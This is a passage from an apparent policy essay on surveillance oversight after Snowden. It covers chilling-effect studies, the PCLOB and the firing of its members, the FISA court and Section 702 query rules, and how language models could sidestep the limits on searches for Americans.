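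The last figure complicates Penney's argument. He calls it statistically insignificant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.010, meaning chance alone would produce a change this large about once in a hundred times. The result depends on how he treats autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the previous month's. When he corrects for it, the security articles fall by only 7 percent, which is not significant, while the terrorism articles still fall by 25 percent. The gap between the two groups is 7 percentage points without the correction and 18 with it.

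The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's care but pointed out that his article data counted only desktop visits, while readers were moving to phones. This mainly weakens his claim about the long-term trend. Penney contrasted the decline in visits to the terrorism articles with continued growth in total Wikipedia visits, which included every platform. A gradual move to phones could produce that contrast by itself, though it would not explain a sharp fall in a single month.

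The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later used Penney's findings as evidence in its lawsuit against the NSA's upstream collection. The Justice Department hired an expert, Salzberg, to examine them, as he explains in the *Salzberg Declaration*. In the *Second Salzberg Declaration*, Salzberg (2019) argued that the comparison articles were unsuitable, that the data stopped too early to show an effect in 2015, and that nothing tied the drop to upstream collection in particular. In the *Second Penney Declaration*, Penney (2019) replied that Salzberg had departed from standard practice by plotting the articles one by one, on a scale that made most of them invisible. The case ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

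Salzberg's point about upstream collection mattered to the lawsuit but matters less to public trust, because readers were reacting to the news as a whole. His complaint about the comparison groups is harder to dismiss, because visits to the security articles fell.

### Searches on Google

Alex Marthews, a privacy activist, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at MIT's business school, studied the same question using Google data from the United States and its ten largest trading partners, including Britain. They followed weekly searches during 2013 for 282 terms, taken from the Homeland Security list, Google's list of the year's most popular searches and a list of embarrassing topics. Almost 6,000 online workers rated how likely each term was to get a person into trouble with the government or with a friend.

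Marthews and Tucker tested whether searches for sensitive terms moved differently from searches for ordinary ones after 6 June, allowing for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and anything that affected all searches in a given week. In the United States, searches that seemed more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by 3.3 points on Google's index, which runs from 0 to 100. In the other countries they fell by 1.9 points. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend also fell slightly abroad, but not in the United States.

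The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2015 paper describes a fall of roughly 10 percent. A year earlier, Tucker put the fall in American searches at about 5 percent, in an account Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. According to Penney, the version published in 2017 put the fall at 4 percent.

Two of the paper's checks are persuasive. When Marthews and Tucker pretended that the leaks had happened in June 2012, they found no effect, so an ordinary summer lull does not explain the drop. When they used only the five weeks before and after the first story, the American result held. Their control for news coverage is much weaker. It counts stories by country and week, so it has the same value for "dirty bomb" as for a film title and cannot explain why searches for one fell more than searches for the other. Adding it leaves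 the main estimates unchanged to the last printed digit.

The statistics blog StatsChat (2014) also objected that, in an early version of the study, searches in other categories had fallen too. If people also searched less for topics that would interest only their friends, fear of the government may not be the reason. The 2015 paper partly answers this objection, at least for the United States, by separating worry about the government from worry about friends.

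These studies measured avoidance, and people who avoid a topic do not necessarily become more interested in privacy. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) tracked American web users from May 2013 to January 2014. Visits to privacy-related pages rose by 4 percent in the first week and then fell below their earlier level, even though media coverage continued. Use of Tor, a system that hides a person's location and browsing, grew by at most 10 percent, or 15,000 people, for a few weeks. The birth of Prince George in July 2013 drew far more searches than privacy did. The avoidance and the limited interest in privacy can both be true, since skipping a Wikipedia page takes no skill, while using Tor takes some effort.

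### Whether the distrust extends to AI

None of these studies asked people about AI, and there is little evidence that Snowden's disclosures changed attitudes to government AI. Pew's questions described phone and internet data, so the answers don't show whether people minded that computers did much of the sorting. Los Angeles residents later campaigned against police software, and Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, but neither group is a representative sample of the public.

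Someone who objects to a state AI program may distrust the agency that runs it, the technology, or the party in power. Each kind of distrust calls for a different remedy. A stronger court or review board might reassure people who distrust the agency, but it would do little for those who think the software is unreliable whoever uses it. People who distrust the president's party could drop their objection after an election, even if the program stayed the same.

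The American search data fit distrust of the agency best, because people avoided topics that might interest the government but not those that might embarrass them in front of friends. Abroad, both kinds of search fell, which suggests a broader unease about being watched online. Distrust of agencies can also be hard to separate from distrust of technology. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 56 percent of members outside the United States said PRISM had made them less likely to use an American cloud service. Their only objection to the technology may have been that it was within the US government's reach.

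Approval differed by party. In mid-June 2013, with a Democrat in the White House, 58 percent of Democrats approved of the data collection, compared with 45 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of independents. Pollsters would have to ask the same question under presidents of both parties to tell whether this reflected loyalty to the president or a lasting difference between the parties. By early 2015, however, Pew Research Center found no notable partisan difference in who had changed their behaviour. Partisanship may influence what people tell pollsters about a program more than it influences whether they feel watched.

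It is also uncertain whether openness would make people more willing to accept such programs. In an experiment that Penney describes, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded participants that the government might intercept their online activity. They became less willing to express political views, especially if they thought their opinions were unpopular. So disclosure alone can make people more guarded. Stoycheff did not test whether participants would have felt safer knowing that a judge had to approve the surveillance. A direct test for AI would describe the same program to everyone but randomly vary which agency ran it, whether it used AI, which party was in power and whether a court had to approve its use.

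### Cause and timing

The case that the leaks caused the changes in reading and searching rests mostly on timing. The news could have reached any internet user, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and Penney's data do not show which country a reader was in. The first stories about the phone records and PRISM appeared a day apart, so nobody can separate their effects.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 complicates the timing. It may have raised interest in terrorism that spring, in which case a return to normal in June would look like fear of surveillance. The 2012 check in the Google study would not detect this. The five-week comparison is more helpful because it begins in early May, after the first rush of news about the bombing, and still shows a fall in the United States.

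Linking the leaks to present attitudes toward AI is harder still, because many other things have shaped those attitudes since 2013, including chatbots and worries about jobs. Even if a survey found that people who distrust the NSA also distrust government AI, it would not show that the leaks were the reason. Some people trust institutions less in general and would probably have been wary of both anyway.

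## Review boards: what they can see, say and stop

Most people will never see inside a classified program, so their trust in it depends partly on whether someone independent has examined it. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board often does this, and it wrote the most detailed public accounts of the phone-records program and of Section 702. Its members can read secret files, publish conclusions and advise the president and Congress, but they cannot order an agency to stop anything.

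### How the Board works

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004, on the 9/11 Commission's recommendation, and placed it inside the White House. In 2007 a member resigned in protest at White House edits to the Board's first report. Congress rebuilt it that year as an independent agency within the executive branch. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, for staggered six-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party. The Board needs a quorum of three to conduct official business. Presidents were slow to fill the seats, and the first full-time chairman, David Medine, took office only weeks before Snowden's leaks.

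The Board can obtain classified documents from any executive agency and interview officials. It must ask the attorney general to subpoena anyone outside the government, and in 2015 Congress barred it from demanding information about covert action. Because its mandate covers counterterrorism, it can examine a broad program such as Section 702, which agencies use partly against terrorists, but not a system for tracking a foreign navy.

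In 2016, The Intercept reported that the Board had no enforcement powers and no way to publicly challenge an agency that used secrecy to hide abuse. Much of its daily work was talking informally with intelligence agencies. Medine considered early advice one of the Board's most important functions and compared it to a lawyer's advice to a client. That year the House Intelligence Committee approved a provision requiring the Board to tell Congress whenever it disagreed with an agency, even in informal discussions. The Board feared that this requirement would lead agencies to stop asking for its opinion.

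Private advice can change a program before it does harm, but outsiders have trouble judging whether it has. In July 2024 PCLOB closed a review of how border officials use airline passengers' records. Its *Oversight Reports*, a list of publications, credits the review with changes that reduced the risk to Americans' privacy. The Board announced the end of the project in a letter, so the public has to take much of that claim on trust.

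### The phone-records report

The Board's report on the phone records, published on 23 January 2014, was its most successful. Three of the five members raised legal objections to the program and advised the government to end it. They also examined whether it worked. Officials had defended the program by citing terrorist cases whose details were secret, but the Board could read the files.

The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. In one case the records helped identify a terrorism suspect unknown to the FBI, but he was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

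The two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They considered the government's reading of the statute reasonable and thought the majority had defined success too narrowly. In their view, the records could be useful without exposing a plot, for example by showing that terrorists abroad had no contacts in the United States. But all five members agreed on ten of the report's twelve recommendations.

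Congress ended the program in the USA FREEDOM Act the following year. The Act also created a panel of outside experts for the FISA court, a version of another Board proposal. The Intercept describes the ban on bulk collection as Congress carrying out the Board's recommendation. The Board deserves some of the credit, but the president's review group, the appeals court and the sunset clause also contributed. The Board's main contribution was to make the program hard to defend on its results, which no outsider could have done without the classified files.

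### Two verdicts on Section 702

The Board judged Section 702 much more favorably. In July 2014 all five members supported the core of the program and made ten recommendations for tightening it. They disagreed about US-person queries, with Medine and Patricia Wald, a retired judge, wanting the FISA court to approve these searches. The other three members did not call for this.

By the time of the Board's second report, in September 2023, the FBI had admitted to improper searches for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested in the 2020 racial justice protests. The Board still unanimously considered the program valuable and wanted Congress to renew it. But its three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, now formed a majority in favor of requiring the court's approval, with exceptions for emergencies. The two Republicans, Beth Williams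 and Richard DiZinno, opposed this.

The April 2024 renewal of Section 702 left out the requirement for court approval of searches. The Board had shown that the phone records were nearly useless, but it could not say the same of Section 702, and the intelligence agencies fought hard against needing a court's approval for their searches. An advisory board seems to have the most influence over programs that the agencies running them can do without.

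The split votes in the 2023 report also gave Congress useful information that a single agreed text might have hidden. Members with access to the same secrets agreed about the program's value but disagreed about how to protect Americans.

Reviews could also take years, during which an AI system could go through many versions. In July 2014 the Board announced that it would examine counterterrorism activities under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much American spying abroad. Its report on one of them, XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching intercepted internet data, came six years later, in December 2020, with classified passages removed. LeBlanc complained in a separate statement that the Board had described the system more than it had scrutinised it.

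### The firings

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed LeBlanc and Felten and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and the administration fired them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The administration also fired Franklin. One seat was already vacant, so only Williams remained, leaving the Board two members short of a quorum.

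LeBlanc and Felten, whom Trump had nominated in his first term, sued in February. They alleged that the firings were meant solely to deny the Board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy and civil liberties. Franklin did not join the suit.

The case went to Reggie Walton, the judge who had restricted the NSA's searches of phone records in 2009. The Board's statute does not explicitly limit the president's power to fire its members, so the two had to show that Congress had implied a limit. In MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025), they point out that the 2007 law gave members fixed terms and deleted an earlier provision that members served at the president's "pleasure". Walton accepted the argument and on 21 May 2025 ordered the Board to treat both men as members.

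The order lasted less than six weeks before three appeals judges suspended it on 1 July while the government appealed. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) explains that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power to remove officials. The Supreme Court had occasionally inferred such a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does, and the PCLOB only analyses and advises. The Board's lack of power therefore counted against its members' independence. LeBlanc and Felten warned that the Board would lose its quorum, but the judges noted that the Supreme Court had sided with the government in a similar dispute despite the same warning.

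### Trump v. Slaughter

In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold to wait for a larger one. That case began in March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Her termination letter, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules Independent Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), explained that her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities". Federal law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and independent agencies had relied on the decision ever since.

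On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission exercises executive power, all of which the Constitution gives to the president (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had given the president "unbridled authority" and brushed aside precedent. The next day the Court declined to take the case of a fired member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

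In a separate 5–4 ruling on the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently and let Lisa Cook, one of its governors, keep her post while her lawsuit continued. Roberts cited a national tradition of protecting central banking from politics, but oversight boards for surveillance or AI have no comparable history.

*Slaughter* does not automatically settle the PCLOB case. The appeals judges had already indicated that Congress probably did not limit the president's power to fire the Board's members at all. If it did, a court would still have to decide whether the Constitution allows that limit. The members could argue that the reasoning about the Federal Trade Commission does not apply to them, because a board that only gives advice exercises no executive power. But they are also senior officials who report only to the president, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* weighs against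 limits on firing such officials.

A ruling of 10 November 2026 suggests that some protections against dismissal can survive. The administration had tried to fire Michael Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Writing for the appeals court in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026) held that the administration needed the approval of a separate advisory board, because Congress had expressly given that board the final decision. She found this requirement consistent with the president's constitutional powers. The PCLOB's statute has no such express provision, and Abramowitz worked in an agency with its own chief executive, so the ruling may help Congress design future safeguards more than it helps LeBlanc and Felten.

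Their case was still undecided in mid-November. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to rule for them. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel had considered removals from two little-known boards, probably including theirs.

Winning the lawsuit would now achieve little by itself. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and under Walton's order he could have stayed for at most another year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he returned, he and Williams would be the only members and the Board would still lack a quorum. A president can therefore get much of the benefit of removing members unlawfully because the lawsuit takes so long.

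### Reports from a board of one

The Board kept publishing after it lost its quorum, under a policy it had adopted in October 2024 that allowed staff to issue reports without one. In a September 2025 report, staff concluded that intelligence agencies had adopted the privacy safeguards President Biden ordered in 2022. The finding mattered in Europe because the arrangement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relies on those safeguards.

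In November 2025, staff of the US privacy board published a report on the FBI's use of open-source information in counterterrorism. This is material that anyone can find or buy, such as social media posts and commercial databases. *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025) reported that AI had become key to this work, including facial recognition from Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs gathered from the internet. The staff report was also the first to disclose the FBI's use of commercially available information, which is personal data that agencies buy from brokers instead of obtaining by court order. Staff found that the FBI did not use real-time location data available from mobile phone companies.

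That report is good evidence that a weakened board can still be useful. Staff named particular tools and described the rules for using them, which gave digital rights groups something specific to object to. The groups said the findings raised serious privacy concerns.

The next major report caused more trouble. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board issued it on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, and called Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. Section 702 information from the NSA appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, up from 59 percent the year before. Staff found that the NSA and FBI had followed the targeting rules more than 99.8 percent of the time, and that the 2024 reforms appeared to be improving the FBI's compliance.

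The staff also worried that the FBI might be searching for information about Americans too rarely. Its searches had fallen steeply since 2023, and officials had cited paperwork, weariness with audits and fear of punishment for mistakes as possible reasons. The report warned that agents who avoided appropriate searches could miss threats. In 2023, the Board's majority had been far more concerned about improper searches.

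Civil liberties groups attacked the report immediately. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that Congress designed the Board to be multi-member and independent, and argued that it was now neither. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the document "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden noted that the Board's only member had served in Trump's first administration.

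A spokesperson replied that professional staff had written the report under rules that a full board had adopted. According to a footnote, a board with a quorum approved the project in December 2024, before the firings. This is a good answer to the charge that Williams invented the project or broke the Board's rules, but not to the main objection, because the full board never voted on the findings. Williams, the one remaining member, had just seen the president fire the others and had no colleague with the same access who could publish a dissent.

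The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, is more favourable. It argues that the report should reassure members of Congress who doubted that the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith. The figures have outside support, since the Justice Department's inspector general and the FISA court had both noticed better compliance at the FBI in 2025. But some of the assurances came from the government itself. For example, the staff relayed the government's word that it had made narrow use of its new power to require more companies to assist with surveillance.

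The report is more reliable as a description of the program than as a judgment on it. Whether the FBI's caution is healthy or dangerous depends on how one weighs privacy against security, and Congress gave that question to a board with members from both parties because people disagree about it. A notice above the Board's list of reports does not help its reputation for independence either. The notice declares any part of the older documents that conflicts with the president's executive orders "inoperative and discontinued".

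### An AI mandate for the Board

Before the firings, the PCLOB seemed well suited to oversee AI in national security. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended strengthening the Board's role. Legilist's *AI in Counterterrorism Oversight Enhancement Act* summarises a bill that would require the Board to continually review AI used in counterterrorism and decide whether it protects privacy and civil liberties. The bill would also let the Board obtain information on how developers had trained and tested a system.

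That access would fill a gap. The Board can already study some AI, and its staff have reported on facial recognition at airport security checkpoints and on the FBI's tools. But a written policy may reveal little about how often a system fails or whom it misidentifies. To learn that, a reviewer needs the test results and preferably a chance to run new tests.

The bill would not fix the Board's other weaknesses. The Board's AI mandate would still be limited to counterterrorism, so it would not cover a model that picks military targets in a conventional war. The Board still could not suspend a system. It would also need members who could understand the evidence, and the administration had fired Felten, a computer scientist. Without a quorum, a larger mandate would mostly add to the material the same small staff had to review.

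### The West Midlands committee

In 2019 West Midlands Police, the English force that covers Birmingham, and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a more modest body, a data ethics committee. It is in one way more useful, because its advisers see a tool before officers use it. Its independent members have backgrounds in fields such as law, data science and human rights. The force's data scientists bring them proposals for new software, often while a model is still in development. The committee can support a project, ask for changes or more information, or advise against it, and it publishes its papers and minutes.

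Its best-known case was a tool called Most Serious Violence, which was meant to predict which people already in police records would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within the next two years. West Midlands Police led the work as part of a national program that the Home Office had given at least £10 million. The developers used records of about 2.4 million people from the West Midlands and 1.1 million from West Yorkshire, and at first reported accuracy of up to 75 percent.

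Then the project's own team found a coding error in the way they had defined the training data. Wired reported in August 2020 that accuracy fell below 20 percent in both regions once the error was corrected. The committee unanimously rejected the project that summer. The police stopped developing the tool in that form and never used it in an operation.

The committee's advice was not binding, because the chief constable makes the final decision. The police followed it, but they had little reason to overrule their advisers to keep a tool that had stopped working. An accurate but intrusive tool would have been a harder test. The committee also depended on the developers to report the error, much as the FISA court had learned from the government that the NSA had described upstream collection incorrectly.

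Even so, early review let the committee object before officers had come to rely on the tool and before anyone had been stopped or watched because of a score. By contrast, the NSA had been collecting phone records for more than twelve years by the time the PCLOB reported on them. Publication also helped, because reporters learned from the committee's papers that a government-funded system had failed. An intelligence agency could not publish as much, but it could show a cleared board its test results before putting a system into use.

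Neither body has much protection from the people it reviews. No statute established the West Midlands committee, so the force and the commissioner could close it. The PCLOB has a statute, but its quorum rule allowed the president to disable the Board by firing three members. The rule was meant to stop one or two members from speaking for the whole Board. Congress could let the remaining members keep investigating without a quorum while making clear that they speak only for themselves. It could also require agencies to answer recommendations publicly, regardless of who remains on the Board.

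A more ambitious reform would move the reviewers out of the executive branch. *Slaughter* concerned the president's control over executive officials, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, belongs to Congress, and the president cannot fire its head. A president would find it harder to remove the members of a similar office for surveillance and AI. But agencies would probably tell that office less, because they would have less reason to show Congress's own investigators an unfinished plan and ask what was wrong with it.

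## Court approval and the gap that AI opens

Unlike a review board, which can only advise, a judge can refuse permission for surveillance. Judges in the United States and Britain now approve much of the surveillance that Snowden revealed, and European courts have pressed both countries to add safeguards. Most of these rules apply when an agency collects messages or when an analyst searches them for a particular person. They are poorly suited to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can read a whole collection of messages and pick out people nobody has named.

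### The yearly ruling on Section 702

The certifications that the FISA court reviews each year now cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. The accompanying targeting procedures control whose messages the agencies may collect, the minimization procedures limit how they keep and share information about Americans, and the querying procedures control how analysts search the stored data. A judge must find that the certifications and procedures comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment, both as written and as carried out. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the court's latest approval runs until March 2027, so the procedures still apply.

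The review can be quick. The government applied on 5 March 2024, and Judge Anthony Trenga approved the request 30 days later, on 4 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The panel of outside experts that the court gained in 2015 includes amici curiae ("friends of the court"), lawyers with security clearances who can argue against the government's position. For the 2021 certifications, the court appointed Amy Jeffress to consider whether NSA searches concerning travellers complied with the Fourth Amendment, according to Georgetown Law's *Document Links*. Since April 2024, the court has had to appoint at least one such lawyer for every yearly certification, unless the judge finds that doing so would be inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay.

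In February 2025 the court rejected the rules that the NSA and the CIA had proposed for handling and searching new material collected under the drug certification. Information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to protect against a threat, while information about a foreigner only has to relate to one, and the proposed rules did not reflect that difference. Under those rules, the agencies might have passed on evidence for ordinary drug prosecutions. They rewrote the rules in March, and the court approved them in April. The court also ordered quarterly statistics and random samples of the searches, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff reported in 2026.

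Outsiders still have little chance to observe the court. The 2024 law let some members of Congress attend the court's hearings, but the Justice Department barred them from taking notes and excluded them from parts of the proceedings. The Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee and its senior Democrat objected.

### Searches for Americans

For every query of raw Section 702 data, the analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. At the FBI, a US-person query also requires a written justification and approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. Bureau auditors and the Justice Department then each review the query. If it concerns a politician or a journalist, the FBI's deputy director has to approve it.

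Congress wrote most of these rules into law in 2024, after years of misuse. Laperruque (2025) lists improper searches for peaceful protesters, members of Congress, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and people an analyst had matched with on a dating app. The number of searches has since fallen sharply:

| Year | US-person terms searched by the FBI | By the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center |
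|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

The FBI's figures, which come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, count each name, number or address once, however often agents searched for it. The board's staff also found that 98.66 percent of the FBI's US-person queries complied with the rules in the year after April 2024. At that rate, about 100 of the 2025 searches would have broken the rules. Laperruque estimated at least 3,400 improper queries for 2022, from a count that included repeated searches. Compliance has improved, but the improvement depends on the FBI and the Justice Department checking themselves.

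Congress had already tried requiring a judge's approval in a few cases. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read the results when it searched for an American in a criminal investigation unrelated to national security. By September 2023, the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have.

### The Hasbajrami ruling

The strongest judicial argument for a warrant comes from the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011 on his way to join a terrorist group. He pleaded guilty, and the government later disclosed that it had used Section 702 surveillance in his case. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that collecting his messages with foreign targets was lawful. But the court treated a later search for an American's messages as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and sent the case back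 to a trial judge to examine the searches.

In a ruling released in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that such searches generally require a warrant. She relied on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching a phone they had lawfully seized. The government claimed that the searches had been too urgent to wait for a warrant, but agents had conducted them over several months, according to *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) by ARI, an advocacy group that supports a warrant requirement. DeArcy Hall still refused to exclude the evidence, because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time.

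Her decision does not bind other courts, and the FISA court disagrees with it. In 2024 that court held that searches for Americans are not separate Fourth Amendment events and that the three sets of procedures together make the searches reasonable. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, defends that view, arguing that a phone can contain almost everything about a person's life, while the Section 702 database holds only what an American wrote to or received from foreign intelligence targets. That distinction is good for a single search, but it weakens if software can combine those messages with location records and other data that agencies have bought.

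### Britain's double lock

Under the double lock in the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister decides that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, then reviews the decision. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal to the head of the commissioners, whose decision is final. In some urgent cases the agency can start before this review, and a commissioner then has three working days to approve the warrant or end it.

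Commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, which British courts use to decide whether an official has acted lawfully and reasonably. During the debates on the bill, critics worried that this would limit commissioners to checking the minister's reasoning. The Act partly meets this objection by requiring commissioners to consider necessity and proportionality carefully enough to fulfil their own privacy duties.

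A bulk warrant still leaves GCHQ a great deal of discretion. It authorises large-scale interception and lists the purposes for which analysts may examine the results. But the agency needs another warrant under the double lock before an analyst can read messages selected by criteria that refer to a particular person known to be in Britain. On this point British residents have more protection than Americans, because a judge has to approve a search aimed at them.

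### Pressure from European courts

The privacy group Big Brother Watch and other campaigners took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights after Snowden's leaks. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber ruled against the system in force before the 2016 Act, when ministers alone signed bulk warrants. It accepted bulk interception in principle but required "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, officials must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

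The judges found three faults in the old British system:

- No independent body approved the warrants.
- Applications for warrants did not describe the categories of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts did not need prior internal approval to use search terms linked to a particular person.

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented in part, thought the ruling had opened the way to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. His complaint resembles Tréguer's paradox, because the court, in ruling against one system, also told governments how to build a lawful one. But the court held that privacy rights apply from the moment of collection, including while machines filter the messages, and that the intrusion becomes more serious as the process continues. That makes it harder for a European government to argue that automated reading does not matter until a human sees the result.

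The European Union's courts had a different source of influence, because EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook's transfers exposed his data to PRISM. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement many companies used for such transfers. In 2020, in *Schrems II*, it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, finding that Section 702 did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to hear their complaints.

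President Biden responded with Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. It requires American signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and lists twelve legitimate objectives and four prohibited ones. The administration also created the Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints from people in approved countries and can order agencies to delete data. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government. The court never tells complainants whether an agency intercepted anything, only that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy.

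The European Commission approved a new transfer deal on this basis in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval. He lost in September 2025. The judges held that EU law did not require prior approval if a court could review the collection afterwards. They also assessed the deal as it stood in 2023, so they did not take into account the later firings at the PCLOB. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025, but the appeal does not suspend the deal.

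### Machine "processing"

In 2023 the FISA court approved a change to the NSA's rules that could matter a great deal for AI. The NSA had redefined "processing" to include any machine-initiated action meant to "identify, curate, label, or organize" intercepted messages, and had excluded processing from its definition of a query. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, this lets the NSA process data without meeting the requirements for queries.

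*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains the limits of the exclusion. Software is doing more than processing if it shows information to a person or uses the information itself for an investigation or intelligence analysis. The court worried, for example, about a program that might put an American on a no-fly list without any human involvement. It reasoned that the threat to privacy comes from inspecting or using the information, whether a person or an algorithm does it. Merely preparing data for a search does much less harm.

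On similar grounds, the court approved an NSA system that automatically selects smaller datasets from a larger pool. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that analyses messages as they arrive but returns results only when an analyst runs a query. The technical details are secret, but according to the Texas note, these tools probably resemble a search engine with a language model inside. That is an inference from heavily redacted documents.

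Such a search engine turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages about similar subjects have similar numbers. It does the same with the analyst's question and retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest. A search for "protest" could then find a message that read "everyone outside the ministry at noon, bring banners", which a keyword search would miss.

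### One request, step by step

Suppose the NSA holds 100,000 messages that it collected under Section 702, some to or from Americans. An analyst asks a language model to list the people in them who may be planning a protest.

The rules on collection applied when the NSA chose its foreign targets. The analyst's request collects nothing new, so those rules do not restrict it.

The model may also have read and labelled the messages before the analyst began work, marking some as political. This reading and labelling seems to count as processing under the NSA's definition, as long as nobody sees the labels or acts on them. No analyst has to justify it, even though the model has read the Americans' messages along with the rest.

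The request is probably a query, which the agencies define as using terms to retrieve stored information. Those terms can be keywords as well as names. The analyst therefore needs a foreign intelligence purpose, supporting facts and a reasonably narrow request. Asking for anyone who may be planning a protest should fail this test, because planning a protest is not in itself foreign intelligence. Asking who may be organising protests on behalf of a hostile government might pass. Neither request names an American, so neither is a US-person query or would appear in the yearly counts. If an FBI agent made the same request, the extra approval would not apply, and auditors would check only a sample of such searches.

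The model might then find an American's email address in one message and search the other messages for it. The FISA court's reasoning suggests that this second search is a US-person query, even though no human typed the address, and that someone should have justified it beforehand. But the model could instead read all 100,000 messages one after another and keep track of who wrote what. It would gather as much information about the American without searching for the address. The published definitions do not settle whether this is part of the analyst's original query, processing, or a use of the data that needs its own justification.

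Suppose the model then returns 40 names, six of them American. This goes beyond processing, because a person can see the list. But the US-person rule depends on the terms that go into a search, so American names in the results do not trigger it. The minimization rules do apply, so the analyst has to delete irrelevant information about the Americans and usually has to replace their names in any report with a label such as "USP1".

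A reader at another agency has to make a formal request to learn who USP1 is, and officials record that request. A language model with access to several reports might work out the person's identity from context without any request, and no rule clearly governs that inference.

British law has a similar gap. An analyst needs an additional warrant only when the search criteria refer to a particular person in Britain, so a search for "people who may be planning a protest" would not require one, though the purposes listed in the bulk warrant would still restrict it.

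### Whether the existing rules are enough

The protest example comes from Patel's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), which argues that agencies can get around the limits on reaching particular Americans by using a model to read everyone's messages. The agencies can follow every rule about names and still learn the information those rules were supposed to protect.

Patel also expects language models to weaken the limits on how long agencies keep data. Agencies generally have to delete material after five years unless someone has reviewed it and found possible intelligence value. If agencies can easily review everything with a model that might find connections a person would miss, analysts have more reason to mark material as worth keeping. The five-year limit would then affect much less of the data.

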